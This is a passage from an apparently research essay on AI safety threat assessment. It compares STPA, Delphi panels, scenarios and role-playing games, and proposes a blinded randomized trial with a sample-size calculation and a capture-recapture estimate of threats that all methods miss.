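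The table's evidence is weakest on finding new threats. Most of those entries rest on one or two cases that the method's own users reported, and people rarely publish an exercise that found nothing. The entries also come from different problems, so they don't show that one method finds more threats than another. Green's experiments on forecasting people's decisions allow a better comparison because they tested several methods on the same conflicts.

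The cost and coverage of these methods suggest some sensible ways to combine them. A 27-cell grid costs almost nothing and can supply situations for a constructed environment, where researchers can test whether a real model misbehaves. STPA suits a company that knows its own procedures and wants to find out who could stop a model. A game makes more sense when the danger depends on how several organisations respond to or misread one another.

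### Counting threats in a fair trial

Some published comparisons cover part of the question. Carlucci and colleagues applied three methods to one company and found that each revealed a different kind of gap. But all three are forms of hazard analysis, and the researchers didn't count how many of the gaps were new. Fröhling and colleagues compared language models with people, but both used the Futures Wheel, so the comparison provides little evidence about the method. Leveson and Thomas say that STPA has identified more causes of accidents than other techniques. Koessler and Schuett note that this is still contested, and that STPA may find different causes rather than additional ones.

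A fair trial would give many teams the same description of an AI system about to go into use. The organisers would randomly assign each team to STPA, a Delphi panel, a written scenario or a role-playing game, and give them all the same number of working hours. Another group would simply list threats, because any method should beat a plain list before anyone pays for it. Every team would submit its threats in the same form, stating who or what causes the harm, by which steps, and what would stop it. Without a common form, judges could tell which method a team had used from details such as a game's plot or STPA's vocabulary.

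Judges who did not know which method had produced each threat would merge duplicates and remove threats that could not happen. They would then search for each remaining threat in literature published before the trial and in the company's plans, to separate threats new to everyone from those that only the company had missed. Two years later, the organisers would check which threats had occurred, including any that no team had predicted.

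The trial would need to be large. If teams typically find ten new threats each, with a standard deviation of four, detecting a difference of three between two methods with 80% probability takes about 28 teams per method. Testing four methods and the plain list would take 140 teams. Organisers could start by comparing only a game with the plain list, which would take 56 teams and test the claim that matters most for simulation.

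The overlap between methods would also give an estimate of how much they all missed. Ecologists use the same calculation to estimate the size of an animal population from two rounds of trapping. If one method finds 40 valid threats, another finds 30, and 12 are on both lists, the estimated total is

40 × 30 / 12 = 100

The two lists contain 58 different threats, so about 42 would remain to be found. This assumes that a threat found by one method is no more likely to be found by the other. Teams that have read the same books will tend to find and miss the same threats, which makes the overlap too large and the estimate of what remains too low. The organisers should therefore recruit some teams from outside AI safety.
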